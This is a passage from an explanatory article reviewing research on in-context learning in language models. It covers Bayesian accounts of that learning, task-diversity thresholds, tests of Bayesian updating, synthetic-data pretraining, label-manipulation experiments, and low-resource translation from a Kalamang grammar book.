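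Amortized inference is a way of computing answers, and it is separate from amortized pretraining cost, which depends on how much people use the model. If people sent GPT-3 twice as many prompts, its pretraining cost per prompt would halve, but it would compute answers the same way. A model used only once would still perform amortized inference, even though the whole cost of pretraining would go toward that one use. So evidence that a model does amortized inference doesn't settle how to count the cost of its pretraining.

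### What can pretraining fix, and what takes more examples?

Xie and colleagues describe what happens as the number of examples goes to infinity. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, give error bounds for finite amounts of pretraining and finite prompts. They consider a model that predicts numbers. To generate each prompt, one draws a task type (say, straight lines or a family of curves), then a particular function of that type, and then some inputs with noisy outputs. The model sees the first k pairs and predicts the function's value at the next input. Its expected squared error splits exactly into two parts:

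error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the one that an ideal Bayesian with the correct prior would make from the same examples. Better or longer pretraining can reduce it. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that even this ideal predictor would have. For example, a line and a curve may both fit the same two points on a graph, and pretraining cannot reveal which one the user has in mind. Only more examples can reduce this uncertainty.

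For the Bayes gap, Wakayama and Suzuki prove an upper bound. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and with a model of suitable size, it is

(pN)^(−2s/(d+2s)) + 1/N

where N is the number of pretraining prompts, p is the number of examples in each, d is the number of values in one example (its inputs plus its output), and s is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how smoothly the ideal prediction changes with the examples. More tasks and longer prompts both help, but longer prompts can't reduce the 1/N term, so the model also needs many different tasks.

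Halving this bound can take a lot of data. With one input and s = 1, the exponent on the first term is −1/2, so halving that term takes four times as much pretraining data. With seven inputs the exponent is −1/5, and it takes 32 times as much. This is an upper bound on the error, so real models may need less data.

The bound on posterior variance is more encouraging. It is the sum of two errors, one from not knowing the task type and one from not knowing the particular function. The first is at most

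5B² · [ ((1−α)/α) · e^(−Dk/2) + (T−1) · e^(−Ck) ]

B is a limit on the size of the outputs, α is the prior probability of the right type, and T is the number of types. D is the smallest average evidence per example against any wrong type, and C is a similar rate that also accounts for how much the evidence fluctuates. As in the calculation above, (1−α)/α is the prior odds against the right type. It is multiplied by a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of examples k. If the types stay equally easy to tell apart as T grows, the context needed grows only with the logarithm of T.

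Once the model has identified the type of task, the remaining error is at most the minimax risk for that type, the worst-case error of the best possible method designed for that type alone. Having many other types in pretraining therefore adds little error after the first few examples. Wakayama and Suzuki conclude that tests with few examples mainly measure whether a model can identify the type, while tests with many also measure how well it learns within that type. In their experiment with a small GPT-2-style transformer and two types of function, about three examples were often enough to identify the type.

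The split itself holds for any model, but the bounds need further assumptions:

- The examples in a prompt are independent, so their order carries no information.
- There is a fixed, finite number of task types, and each example counts, on average, against every wrong one.
- New tasks come from the same mixture as the pretraining tasks.
- For the bound on the Bayes gap, the transformer gives every example equal attention, and training finds the best possible weights.

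The assumption that new tasks resemble the old ones matters most for the dispute about general intelligence, because critics doubt that models can handle tasks unlike those in their training data. Wakayama and Suzuki keep the mixture of tasks the same but let the inputs shift, and show that the Bayes gap then grows at most in proportion to the shift. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets the tasks differ, and its error bound includes an extra term that grows with the distance between the old and new collections of tasks.

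Wakayama and Suzuki also suggest that large language models have so much pretraining data that one can treat it as infinite, which leaves posterior variance as the only error that matters. That simplification is reasonable for predicting how a finished model will perform, but it doesn't help answer the charge of inefficiency, because critics object to the amount of pretraining data.

### Does training favor simple rules?

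The Bayesian account depends entirely on the prior but doesn't explain much about which rules the prior favors. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024) argue in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* that ordinary next-token training favors simple rules because it rewards fast learning.

The argument uses a method of data compression called prequential coding. A learner predicts each item in a dataset from the items before it, and encoding an item takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the learner gave it. With four equally likely categories, each item takes 2 bits while the learner is still guessing. If the learner works out the rule after three items and predicts the rest with certainty, the whole dataset takes 6 bits, compared with 100 bits if it needs 50 items. Next-token training minimizes this same total, apart from the choice of logarithm, so training on many different datasets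 favors a model that learns each one from as few examples as possible.

The connection to simplicity comes from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. The shortest description of a large dataset consists of the rule behind it plus whatever the rule fails to predict:

K(D) = K(p) − log₂ p(D)

K(D) is the complexity of the dataset, K(p) is the complexity of the rule, and the last term is the number of bits needed to encode the data once the rule is known. A rule that memorizes every example makes K(p) large, and a rule that is too crude makes the last term large. A learner that compresses well has probably found a rule that is short and accurate. This argument is indirect, and Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge that minimizing the prequential code is not the same as minimizing the two terms directly.

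The earlier calculation can also account for a rule's simplicity. If a learner assigns a prior probability of 2⁻ᴸ to a rule that takes L bits to write down, a 20-bit rule starts at about a million to one against and needs 13 examples if each example favors it 4 to 1. Every 2 additional bits require one more example. The critics' complaint has a counterpart here, because a full description of the data must include the learner. A pretrained model needs only a few bits to describe each new dataset, but that count leaves out its billions of weights.

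To test the argument, Elmoznino and colleagues trained pairs of small transformers that differed in only one way. One learned to predict the output for a new input, as in normal training, and the other learned to reproduce the output for an input it had already seen. Training therefore didn't penalize the second model for overfitting, which means fitting the noise in the examples along with the rule. The normally trained model predicted new cases better when there were few examples, and its advantage was larger on harder tasks, but the two did equally well with many examples. Given 15 noisy points, the second model fitted needlessly complicated curves.

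However, next-token training doesn't always produce a good learner. In one task, based on the game Mastermind, the model sees guesses at a secret code with their scores and has to predict the score of another guess. With enough data, an ordinary network trained from scratch on each code did better than the transformer learning in context. Elmoznino and colleagues attribute this to the transformer underfitting, since it has only one pass through its layers to work out the code, while the ordinary network can train for as long as it needs.

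GPT-4 did worse still. Its predictions were less accurate than those of a small transformer trained only on Mastermind, and less accurate than giving each score a probability equal to its frequency so far. The model was a 2024 version instructed to reply with just two digits, so it couldn't reason in writing first. The result is weak evidence about what newer models can do when they reason before answering, but it shows that broad pretraining didn't give this model a useful prior for every simple game.

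A defender of the Bayesian account could explain GPT-4's failure at Mastermind by saying that its prior gave the game too little weight, and could have explained a success by saying that the prior gave it enough. Elmoznino and colleagues object to such explanations because nobody specifies the prior in advance. They consider their own account more useful because it refers to the learner and its training objective, which researchers control. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) also treats it as a major obstacle that we neither know nor control what the model is implicitly inferring, and proposes setting the prior deliberately by putting datasets from related tasks into the context. No one can yet look up a large language model's prior odds against a rule and calculate how many examples it will need. The formula makes firm predictions only when researchers choose the training tasks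 and so know what the prior should be.

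## Do trained models behave as the Bayesian account predicts?

When researchers choose the training tasks for a small transformer, they can calculate the ideal answer to every prompt and compare it with the transformer's. If the Bayesian account is right, the transformer should match an ideal Bayesian predictor whose prior covers exactly the training tasks, and it should fail on every other task because that task's prior probability would be zero. Both predictions hold when there are few training tasks, but not when there are many.

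### How many tasks must a model see before it can learn a new one?

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used the same kind of problem as von Oswald and colleagues. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w, and a prompt gives up to 16 noisy examples of y = w·x. Raventós and colleagues took the w for every training prompt from a fixed set, rather than drawing a new one each time, and then tested the transformer on values of w it had never seen.

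They compared its answers with two calculations. The first, which is ideal if the task must be one of the training tasks, averages the values of w from those tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. The second, ridge regression, is ideal if w could be anything. It fits w to the examples directly and pulls the result slightly toward zero.

Suppose w is a single number, the training tasks were w = 1 and w = 4, and the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4). The true w is 2. The first calculation puts nearly all its weight on w = 1, the closer of the two training tasks, and predicts 3 for an input of 3. With the noise level used in the experiments, ridge regression estimates w at about 1.9 and predicts 5.7, close to the correct answer of 6.

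With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the first calculation and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more prompts per task made the transformer rely more on its training tasks. Above the threshold, more prompts per task brought its predictions closer to ridge regression, and its error on new tasks was close to the lowest possible.

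This is surprising because ridge regression has a higher training loss than the first calculation. The transformer did slightly worse on its training tasks than the first calculation would have, but much better on new ones. Its behavior above the threshold is "non-Bayesian" only relative to the training tasks, since ridge regression is Bayesian inference with a prior that covers every possible w. A rule that never appeared in training can therefore still have positive prior probability, and the model can learn it from a few examples.

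The threshold also rose slowly, from roughly 16,000 tasks when w had eight numbers to 33,000 with 16 and 66,000 with 32, even though the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the length of w. So the transformer didn't need training tasks close to every task it might be given.

However, the new tasks were still linear equations, with w drawn from the same distribution as before. The experiment shows that a model trained on a limited sample of tasks from one family can learn other tasks in that family, but it leaves open whether the model can learn a task from a different family. The threshold is also hard to apply to language models because, as Raventós and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has a clear way to count the tasks in a large body of text.

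### Memorizing and generalizing predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same two kinds of behavior in three settings: regression, predicting the next ball drawn from an urn, and labeling items. They call the first a memorizing predictor, which assumes that the current task is one of the training tasks. The second is a generalizing predictor, which assumes only that the task comes from the wider distribution the training tasks came from.

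The transformers went from memorizing to generalizing when they were trained on more distinct tasks. But with an intermediate number of tasks, they went back to memorizing when trained for longer. Other researchers had seen this loss of in-context learning in small image models.

Their explanation is a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. The memorizing predictor usually fits the training data better but is more complex, because it has to store every task. Early in training, the model behaves like the simpler predictor. As it sees more data, the memorizing predictor's better fit starts to outweigh its complexity, and the model switches to memorizing. Adding tasks makes the memorizing predictor more complex and delays the switch, and the delay grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

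Wurgaft and colleagues turned this into a formula that treats training as a Bayesian choice between the two predictors. With three fitted parameters, it predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly without using their weights. The formula also worked under conditions not used to fit it, which answers part of the complaint that Bayesian explanations can fit any result.

On this account, the ability to learn new tasks may be temporary, and how long it lasts depends on the variety of the training data. Raventós and colleagues trained some smaller transformers for four times as long and found that the threshold didn't move, but even longer training might have led to memorization. The Pythia language models, trained on ordinary text, still had the ability at the end of training.

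### A test that works for any prior

Nobody knows a large language model's prior, so researchers can't calculate its ideal answers in the same way. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a test that every Bayesian learner must pass, whatever its prior. The test applies when the order of the data carries no information, as with coin flips or patients in a drug trial.

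The test checks the martingale property: a learner's prediction should stay the same, on average, when the learner imagines more data and then updates on it. Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 flips. A Bayesian who started out considering every bias equally likely gives the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads, from (7 + 1)/(10 + 2). Now the Bayesian imagines one more flip before predicting the flip after it:

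- With probability 2/3 the imagined flip is heads, and the estimate rises to 9/13.
- With probability 1/3 it is tails, and the estimate falls to 8/13.

The average is (2/3 × 9/13) + (1/3 × 8/13) = 26/39 = 2/3, the same as the original estimate. A learner that moved to 0.75 after an imagined head and 0.65 after an imagined tail would average about 0.72, so its estimate would have risen without any new evidence. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

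In one study, Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models were given 50 flips of a simulated coin and had to generate more. When the models generated 25 flips, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, though GPT-4 often didn't. Violations were more common when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 departed from Bayesian predictions under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test written in ordinary language about patients with a symptom and a disease.

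Another test, which bears directly on sample efficiency, is how fast a model's uncertainty shrinks as it sees more examples. A Bayesian's uncertainty about a coin shrinks at a known rate with more flips. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly, so they either learned less from each example or failed to track their own uncertainty. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

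Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian, but they don't expect any model to be exactly Bayesian. Small errors also add up when a model generates a long sequence. A model that goes wrong on 1 percent of steps has a 22 percent chance of at least one error in 25 steps and a 63 percent chance in 100. So they looked for large violations and gave more weight to short sequences. The failures on short sequences are better evidence against the Bayesian account than the drift on long ones. All these models date from 2023 or earlier.

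### Coin flips and belief updates

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion by separating a model's prior from its updates. They measured the probability that models with up to 12 billion parameters gave to "heads" and "tails" in sentences about a coin.

Before seeing any flips, every model favored heads. Telling a model the coin's bias often didn't help. Models without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 percent, whatever bias the prompt stated. Example flips worked better than the description. Three flips brought the predictions much closer to the true bias, although even 100 didn't close the gap completely.

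To see how the models updated their predictions, the researchers gave them 50 flips of a coin that landed heads 75 percent of the time, followed by 50 flips of one that landed heads 25 percent of the time. An ordinary Bayesian calculation, which counts every flip equally, matched the general shape of the models' predictions. A version that gives older flips less weight fitted better. Before adding each new flip, it multiplies the earlier counts of heads and tails by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A flip from k steps ago then has a weight of γᵏ, and the total weight of all flips cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). The table gives each model's best-fitting γ and the limit calculated from it.

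| Model | Discount factor γ | Most evidence the model can hold, in flips |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE 7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Gupta and colleagues describe the discount as slight and attribute most of the error to bad priors. That is hard to reconcile with the table. A learner with γ = 0.47 bases its estimate on the equivalent of two flips, so showing it a hundred barely helps. However, the coin did change halfway through, and a Bayesian who expected changes would also discount old flips. It is reasonable for a model trained on text to expect changes, since the latest paragraph usually predicts the next word better than one from ten pages earlier.

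Studies have reached different conclusions about whether larger models update better. Gupta and colleagues found no improvement with size in the Pythia models, and the largest one was often worse. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared pretrained models from five families and found that larger and more capable ones changed their probabilities more coherently in response to evidence. *BayesBench* (2026) tested models with 100 coin flips and found that larger ones distinguished more clearly between coins with different biases. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50 percent, while larger ones frequently became too confident. Greater size therefore seems to make models respond more to evidence, which brings them closer to Bayes' rule until they overreact.

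Telling a model to use Bayes' rule doesn't eliminate its deviations from the Bayesian answers. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tested models in a simulated courtroom, where they had to decide whether to convict. Large models' judgments correlated moderately with the Bayesian answers, and the deviations remained when the prompt asked for Bayesian updating. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, also found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context, but they think models with suitable tools could already carry out complex updates for scientists.

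### Is approximately Bayesian good enough?

Defenders of the Bayesian account can accept most of these results. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a Bayesian model can help explain a system that only approximates it, and that knowing where the system deviates is itself useful. Cognitive scientists have long used Bayesian models of people in this way. Another position, stated in the title of *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), is that models are Bayesian on average but not in each case. For instance, a model's answer might depend on the order of the examples, while its average over all orders matches Bayes' rule.

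The approximate version is enough for the theory's main claim, that a few examples can pick out a rule because the learner already favors it, but not for predicting how many examples a particular model needs. If a model forgets old examples or becomes too confident, the logarithmic formula for that number gives the wrong answer. The "on average" defense is also little help to users, who normally send one prompt with the examples in one order. And the drift that Falck and colleagues measured was already an average over many generated sequences.

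### Can training make a model more Bayesian?

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model picks one of three flights for a user and is then told which one the user preferred. It has to infer how much the user cares about price, duration, number of stops and departure time. There are at most 625 combinations of preferences, so a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly.

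One copy of Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, learned from the user's true choices, and another learned from the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its mistakes. The untrained model agreed with the program about a third of the time, no better than chance. The copy trained on true choices agreed with it 69 percent of the time, and the copy trained on the program's recommendations agreed 84 percent of the time.

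This measure favors the second copy, since it scores agreement with the program that the copy was trained to imitate. But the second copy also made more sensible errors. When it was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52 percent to the program's second choice and 17 percent to its last choice, compared with 48 and 26 percent for the other copy. A likely reason is that a true choice in an early round depends on preferences that haven't yet been revealed, whereas the program's recommendation reflects the evidence so far.

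The researchers also looked for beliefs about the user inside the models. They trained simple linear readouts, called probes, to recover the program's probabilities from the models' internal vectors. The probes worked in the middle layers of both fine-tuned copies, and better in the one trained on the program's recommendations. Transferring that copy's beliefs into the other improved its recommendations, though not to the same level. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that training on the program's recommendations gives a model better beliefs and makes it better at using them.

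Neither fine-tuned copy was sensitive to the order of the evidence, so a transformer can learn to avoid one of the failures the martingale test is meant to detect. But Gemma 2 hadn't learned to do this task from ordinary pretraining, and the fine-tuning required a program that already had the right prior.

### A language model that has never seen a language

Developers could also choose a prior first and build the pretraining data from it. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) did this in *Learning to Learn a Language*. They trained the Prior-Fitted Language Model (PFLM), a transformer with about 300 million parameters, on 150 billion synthetic tokens and no human text. Each token is a byte, which has one of 256 values.

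A new small random program generates each training sequence. It has between 8 and 32 connected nodes, each holding a number between −1 and 1. At every step, most nodes compute a new number from the nodes they are connected to, using a randomly chosen formula and sometimes a little noise. The other nodes update only every second, fourth or eighth step, or less often, which creates patterns over longer distances. The program then turns the numbers in the first eight nodes into eight bits, which make up one byte. Memorizing old sequences doesn't help because the next one comes from a different program. To predict well, the transformer has to work out from the sequence so far how its program behaves.

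The sequences resemble text statistically, though they have no words or grammar. As in text, a few symbols are common and many are rare, and distant symbols carry some information about each other. The noise also gives every possible sequence a positive probability, which matters because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero.

The researchers then kept the model's weights fixed, gave it Wikipedia text in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, and measured how well it predicted each byte. A model that gives all 256 values equal probability needs 8 bits per byte, and one that always narrows the choice to two equally likely values needs 1. PFLM started at 8 bits and fell to between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language, after a million bytes of context. The languages can't be ranked by difficulty from these figures, because an English letter takes one byte and a Chinese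 character takes three.

A million bytes of English is about 200,000 words, which Patel estimates a person would hear or read in about 100 hours. PFLM learned all its English from those words and had none in its weights to locate, so task location can't explain the result. The experiment shows that a prior for learning languages doesn't have to come from human text.

Human text still had a small influence on the prior, because the researchers chose the settings of their random programs by how well training on those programs transferred to natural language. This passes on far less information than training on text does.

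PFLM still falls far short of competence in a language. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich acknowledge that it predicts Wikipedia less well after a million bytes than modern language models do after trillions of tokens. Predicting bytes is also a narrow test, because a model can improve a great deal at it by learning spelling, common words and stock phrases, without being able to answer a question about the text.

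PFLM was slow to learn which of two three-digit numbers was larger. Even with 8,192 examples in its context, it was right 97 percent of the time when one number was half the other but only 68 percent of the time when they differed by about a fifteenth. Its broad prior let it learn something about almost any sequence, including speech, DNA and piano music, all of which it compressed better than standard compression programs did. But the prior gave the rules of arithmetic too little weight for the model to find them quickly.

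### Using synthetic data to prepare a model for text

An artificial prior can also be a starting point for ordinary training. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich describe earlier work in which Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths started from a Bayesian prior over formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by explicit rules (such as any number of As followed by the same number of Bs). McCoy and Griffiths used meta-learning to transfer this prior into a neural network, a process called prior distillation, and then trained the network on real English, which changed its weights. Their prior was closer to language than PFLM's.

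Lee, Han and colleagues tried a similar approach with larger models in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026). A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbors. Here, a small random neural network sets each grid's rule, and the transformer has to predict how the grid will change. As with PFLM, it can do this only by inferring the rule from what it has seen so far.

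The researchers trained models on 164 million tokens of this data and then on ordinary text, mathematics or code. The largest model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 98 billion tokens of text. When it trained on the automata first, it reached the text-only model's final loss about 1.6 times faster, after roughly 60 billion tokens instead of 98 billion. Starting with 164 million tokens of automata worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of text.

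Most of the benefit came from the attention layers. Compared with models with random weights, models trained on automata had 22 times as many attention heads that match repeated sequences, as induction heads do. This suggests that the models learned a general way of using context from the automata, before training on any text. Lee and colleagues think models learn this skill more slowly from text because they can first improve by learning shallow, local patterns.

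The improvements on reasoning tests were much smaller. On a set of school mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, the share solved rose from 36.6 to 37.9 percent. A 1.6-fold saving is also small compared with the gap between models and people, which is at least a thousandfold. Nobody has yet shown that the saving lasts when a model trains on trillions of tokens.

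## Do the examples teach the model something new?

PFLM was trained only on synthetic data, so it had no English to recall. A model pretrained on ordinary text is harder to judge. If it sorts film reviews correctly after a few examples, it may have learned the task from them or only located an ability it already had. If most few-shot learning only locates existing abilities, it is a weak answer to the charge that AI learns inefficiently, because the model learned everything important in pretraining.

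### The case for task location

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, use translation to argue that the examples don't teach the model anything new. Ten pairs of French and English phrases can't teach anyone French, so a model that translates well after reading them must have learned French already. If the pairs only indicate the task, a clear prompt without them should work just as well.

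They tried this on two GPT-3 models, using a prompt that contained only "French:", the phrase to translate, and "English:". They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a human translation. On the larger model, this prompt scored 33.3 without examples, while ten examples in the original GPT-3 paper's format scored 27.9. Adding ten examples to the new prompt barely changed the score (33.4). Adding just one lowered it to 27.6, apparently because the model took the example for part of a continuing story.

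This evidence is weak because Reynolds and McDonell had the budget to test only one task. On the smaller model, the new prompt scored slightly lower than ten examples in the old format (23.5 against 25.1). Brown and colleagues scored 38.3 with 64 examples on the larger model, higher than any of these results, and Reynolds and McDonell couldn't rerun that test. Translation is also the easiest case for Reynolds and McDonell's view, since GPT-3's developers expected the ability to translate to come from pretraining.

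The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects to the title *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* on similar grounds. He would reserve "learning" for changes to the weights unless someone justifies a wider use, and he would have preferred a title about how much models can do without fine-tuning. His objection is partly about wording, but he also suspects that a prompt only indicates which task the model should do, and experiments can test that.

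### Random labels

If examples only locate a task, it shouldn't matter much whether their answers are right. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, using 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions and six models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3. They gave the models 16 examples with each question. Then they replaced the correct answer, or label, in every example with one drawn at random from the possible answers, so a glowing review might be labeled "negative".

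Replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Examples with random labels were still generally much better than no examples.

Other changes lowered scores more. When the researchers replaced the inputs with unrelated sentences, scores usually fell by 3 to 16 points. When they replaced the labels with random English words, models that predict the label directly lost 5 to 16 points. With only the inputs or only the labels, models did about as well as with no examples, or worse. So the examples helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and what format to use.

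Min and colleagues conclude that these models do not learn new tasks from a prompt if "learning" means working out which inputs go with which labels. In a broader sense they do, because they adapt to the material and answer more accurately. The researchers add that few-shot prompting may fail on any task where the model hasn't already learned the connection between inputs and labels.

However, a learner that uses every label could also keep its accuracy when the labels are random. Suppose a perfect Bayesian learner has two possible rules, one in which "positive" means a favorable review and another in which the labels are reversed. Its prior favors the ordinary rule, and it assigns each label a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. Each correct label then favors the ordinary rule 9 to 1, and each wrong label favors the reversed rule by the same ratio. Among 16 random labels, about eight will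 be right and eight wrong, so the evidence cancels out. The learner then falls back on its prior and typically loses no accuracy.

The experiment therefore shows that a model doesn't need correct labels for a familiar task. It can't show that the model ignores labels or couldn't learn an unfamiliar task from them. Consistently wrong labels are a better test, because in the example above, seven in a row would outweigh prior odds of a million to one against the reversed rule.

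Min and colleagues also tried labels that were all wrong. GPT-J's performance dropped by nearly 10 percent on classification, but on multiple-choice questions the model kept 97 percent of its improvement from examples. The multiple-choice result makes sense, because wrong answers to unrelated questions don't follow any rule a model could learn. MetaICL, a small model trained specifically to learn from examples, kept 92 percent of its improvement even on classification, which is harder to dismiss. These figures are averages, and results varied by dataset. Random labels, for example, lowered GPT-J's score by almost 14 points on one set of sentences from financial news.

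### Flipped and meaningless labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples of each class with the labels reversed, then scored the answers against the correct labels. A model that follows the examples should score below 50 percent on questions with two possible answers.

The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 percent with ordinary labels to 22.5 percent with reversed ones. Following the reversed examples perfectly would have lowered it to 9.7 percent. Small models barely changed their answers. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell only to about 50 percent, as if the examples had canceled its prior knowledge without reversing it. This fits Min and colleagues' results, since GPT-3 was the largest model they tested.

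Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar". Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, the versions of Google's PaLM with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters scored near chance, while the version with 540 billion scored well above it. The developers trained all three versions on the same data in the same way, so size is the likely reason. Adding more examples also helped large models more than small ones.

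Instruction tuning had two opposite effects. It improved the smallest PaLM model's accuracy with "foo" and "bar" by 9.6 points, so it made the model better at learning what new labels meant. But with reversed labels, the accuracy of instruction-tuned PaLM models never fell below chance, while the versions without that tuning fell as low as 31 percent. Tuning seems to have made the models rely more on the ordinary meanings of words. All these models date from 2022 or earlier, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current systems.

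*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reached a similar conclusion with newer models. It compared how well LLaMA and Falcon models learn from ordinary and reversed labels when given as many examples as the tests allow. A learner that took its rule entirely from the examples would do equally well with both. The models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels on tasks they could do at all with ordinary ones. So a model can learn from the labels and still be biased toward what it learned in pretraining.

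These experiments refute the claim that models never use the labels, but the models learn very little from the examples. A model needs only one bit of information from them to reverse "positive" and "negative", or to work out which is "foo". Its ability to tell a good review from a bad one still comes from pretraining. Wei and colleagues' large models also managed a harder task, which was to label lists of numbers according to a weighted sum. Knowing about film reviews doesn't help with this task, so the examples have to supply more of the rule.

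### New words

Brown and colleagues judged GPT-3's use of made-up words by eye. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, measured the same ability. Their method, Minnow, is a form of meta-learning that trains a model on thousands of short word-learning exercises. Each exercise contains several sentences that use the same word, replaced by a placeholder. If the word is "ski" and the placeholder is "dax", one sentence might be "Susie learned to dax last winter" and another "People dax on tall mountains where there's lots of snow". The model learns to predict each sentence from the ones before it, which is easier if it works out what the word means. The placeholder is the same for every word, so memorizing a meaning for it wouldn't help.

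They trained small models from scratch on two collections of text. One was speech to children (5.8 million training tokens), and the other was a mixture that included children's books and Wikipedia (7.8 million). Each contains about as much language as a child hears in a year. To test a model, they gave it four unfamiliar words, with four example sentences for each, and asked which of the words belonged in a new sentence. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

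| Model | Speech to children | Mixed text |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25 | 25 |
| Small model trained with Minnow | 72 | 77 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 71 | 78 |
| Llama 3 fine-tuned with Minnow | 79 | 87 |

The small models can't have recalled the answers, because the researchers had removed the test words from their training data. Llama 3 may well have recalled some, since it had surely read about skiing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also note that a model could succeed by matching topics, such as pairing one sentence about snow with another.

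They therefore ran a test in which topics were no help. For example, the model saw one sentence that used a new word as a noun and another that used a different new word as a verb. It then had to decide which word fitted an unrelated sentence. Llama 3 was right 64 percent of the time and the fine-tuned version 83 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The fine-tuned model could also write rough definitions. One test described a collector who examined an antique watch and sighed that it was a "swiz", which disappointed the seller. The model defined the word as "a thing that is not genuine or authentic". The correct definition is a deception or trick, so the model's answer included the fakeness but left out the intent to deceive.

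This is good evidence that a model can learn how to learn words without trillions of tokens. But the small models had help that children don't get, because the researchers grouped the sentences by word and marked the word in each one. The small models also matched Llama 3 only on this test, not in general ability.

The fine-tuning changed only the vectors for two special tokens in Llama 3, the placeholder and a separator between sentences. Such a small change can't have taught the model much about English. It probably gave the model a clearer signal to use a skill it already had, as task location predicts, but here the skill was learning new words. A model can therefore use an ability from pretraining to learn something that pretraining never covered.

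### A language from a grammar book

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and very little written text. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used Kalamang to test whether a model could learn to translate a language from a grammar book in its prompt. Models made real progress but did worse than a person who had studied the same materials. Many people took this as evidence that a model could read about a language's rules and then apply them.

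Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, tested which part of the book helped the model translate. They separated its examples (sentences, phrases and words with English translations) from its grammatical explanations, and gave them to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash together or separately. They scored the translations with CHRF++, which counts the letter sequences and words that a translation shares with a reference translation, so a higher score is better.

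| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the translated examples, although they make up less than a fifth of the book. The explanations added 3.6 points in one translation direction and nothing in the other. Aycock and colleagues think even the 3.6 points came from extra vocabulary, since they could predict the scores from the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt. When they also gave Gemini a word list and 400 more sentence pairs, it scored 40.7 into Kalamang without the explanations and 43.7 with them. Into English, it scored 46.6 without them and 46.1 with them.

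Task location can't explain the improvement over an empty prompt, because Gemini had essentially no prior knowledge of Kalamang to locate. A program that translated word by word scored only 18.9 and 18.2, so the model also did much more than look up words. But it doesn't seem to have learned grammar by reading explanations of it, although that apparent ability is what impressed people about the original result.

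Aycock and colleagues did find that some grammatical information helps with other tasks. Gemini scored up to 3 points higher at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones when a list of the language's general features, such as its word order, was added to the translated examples in the prompt.

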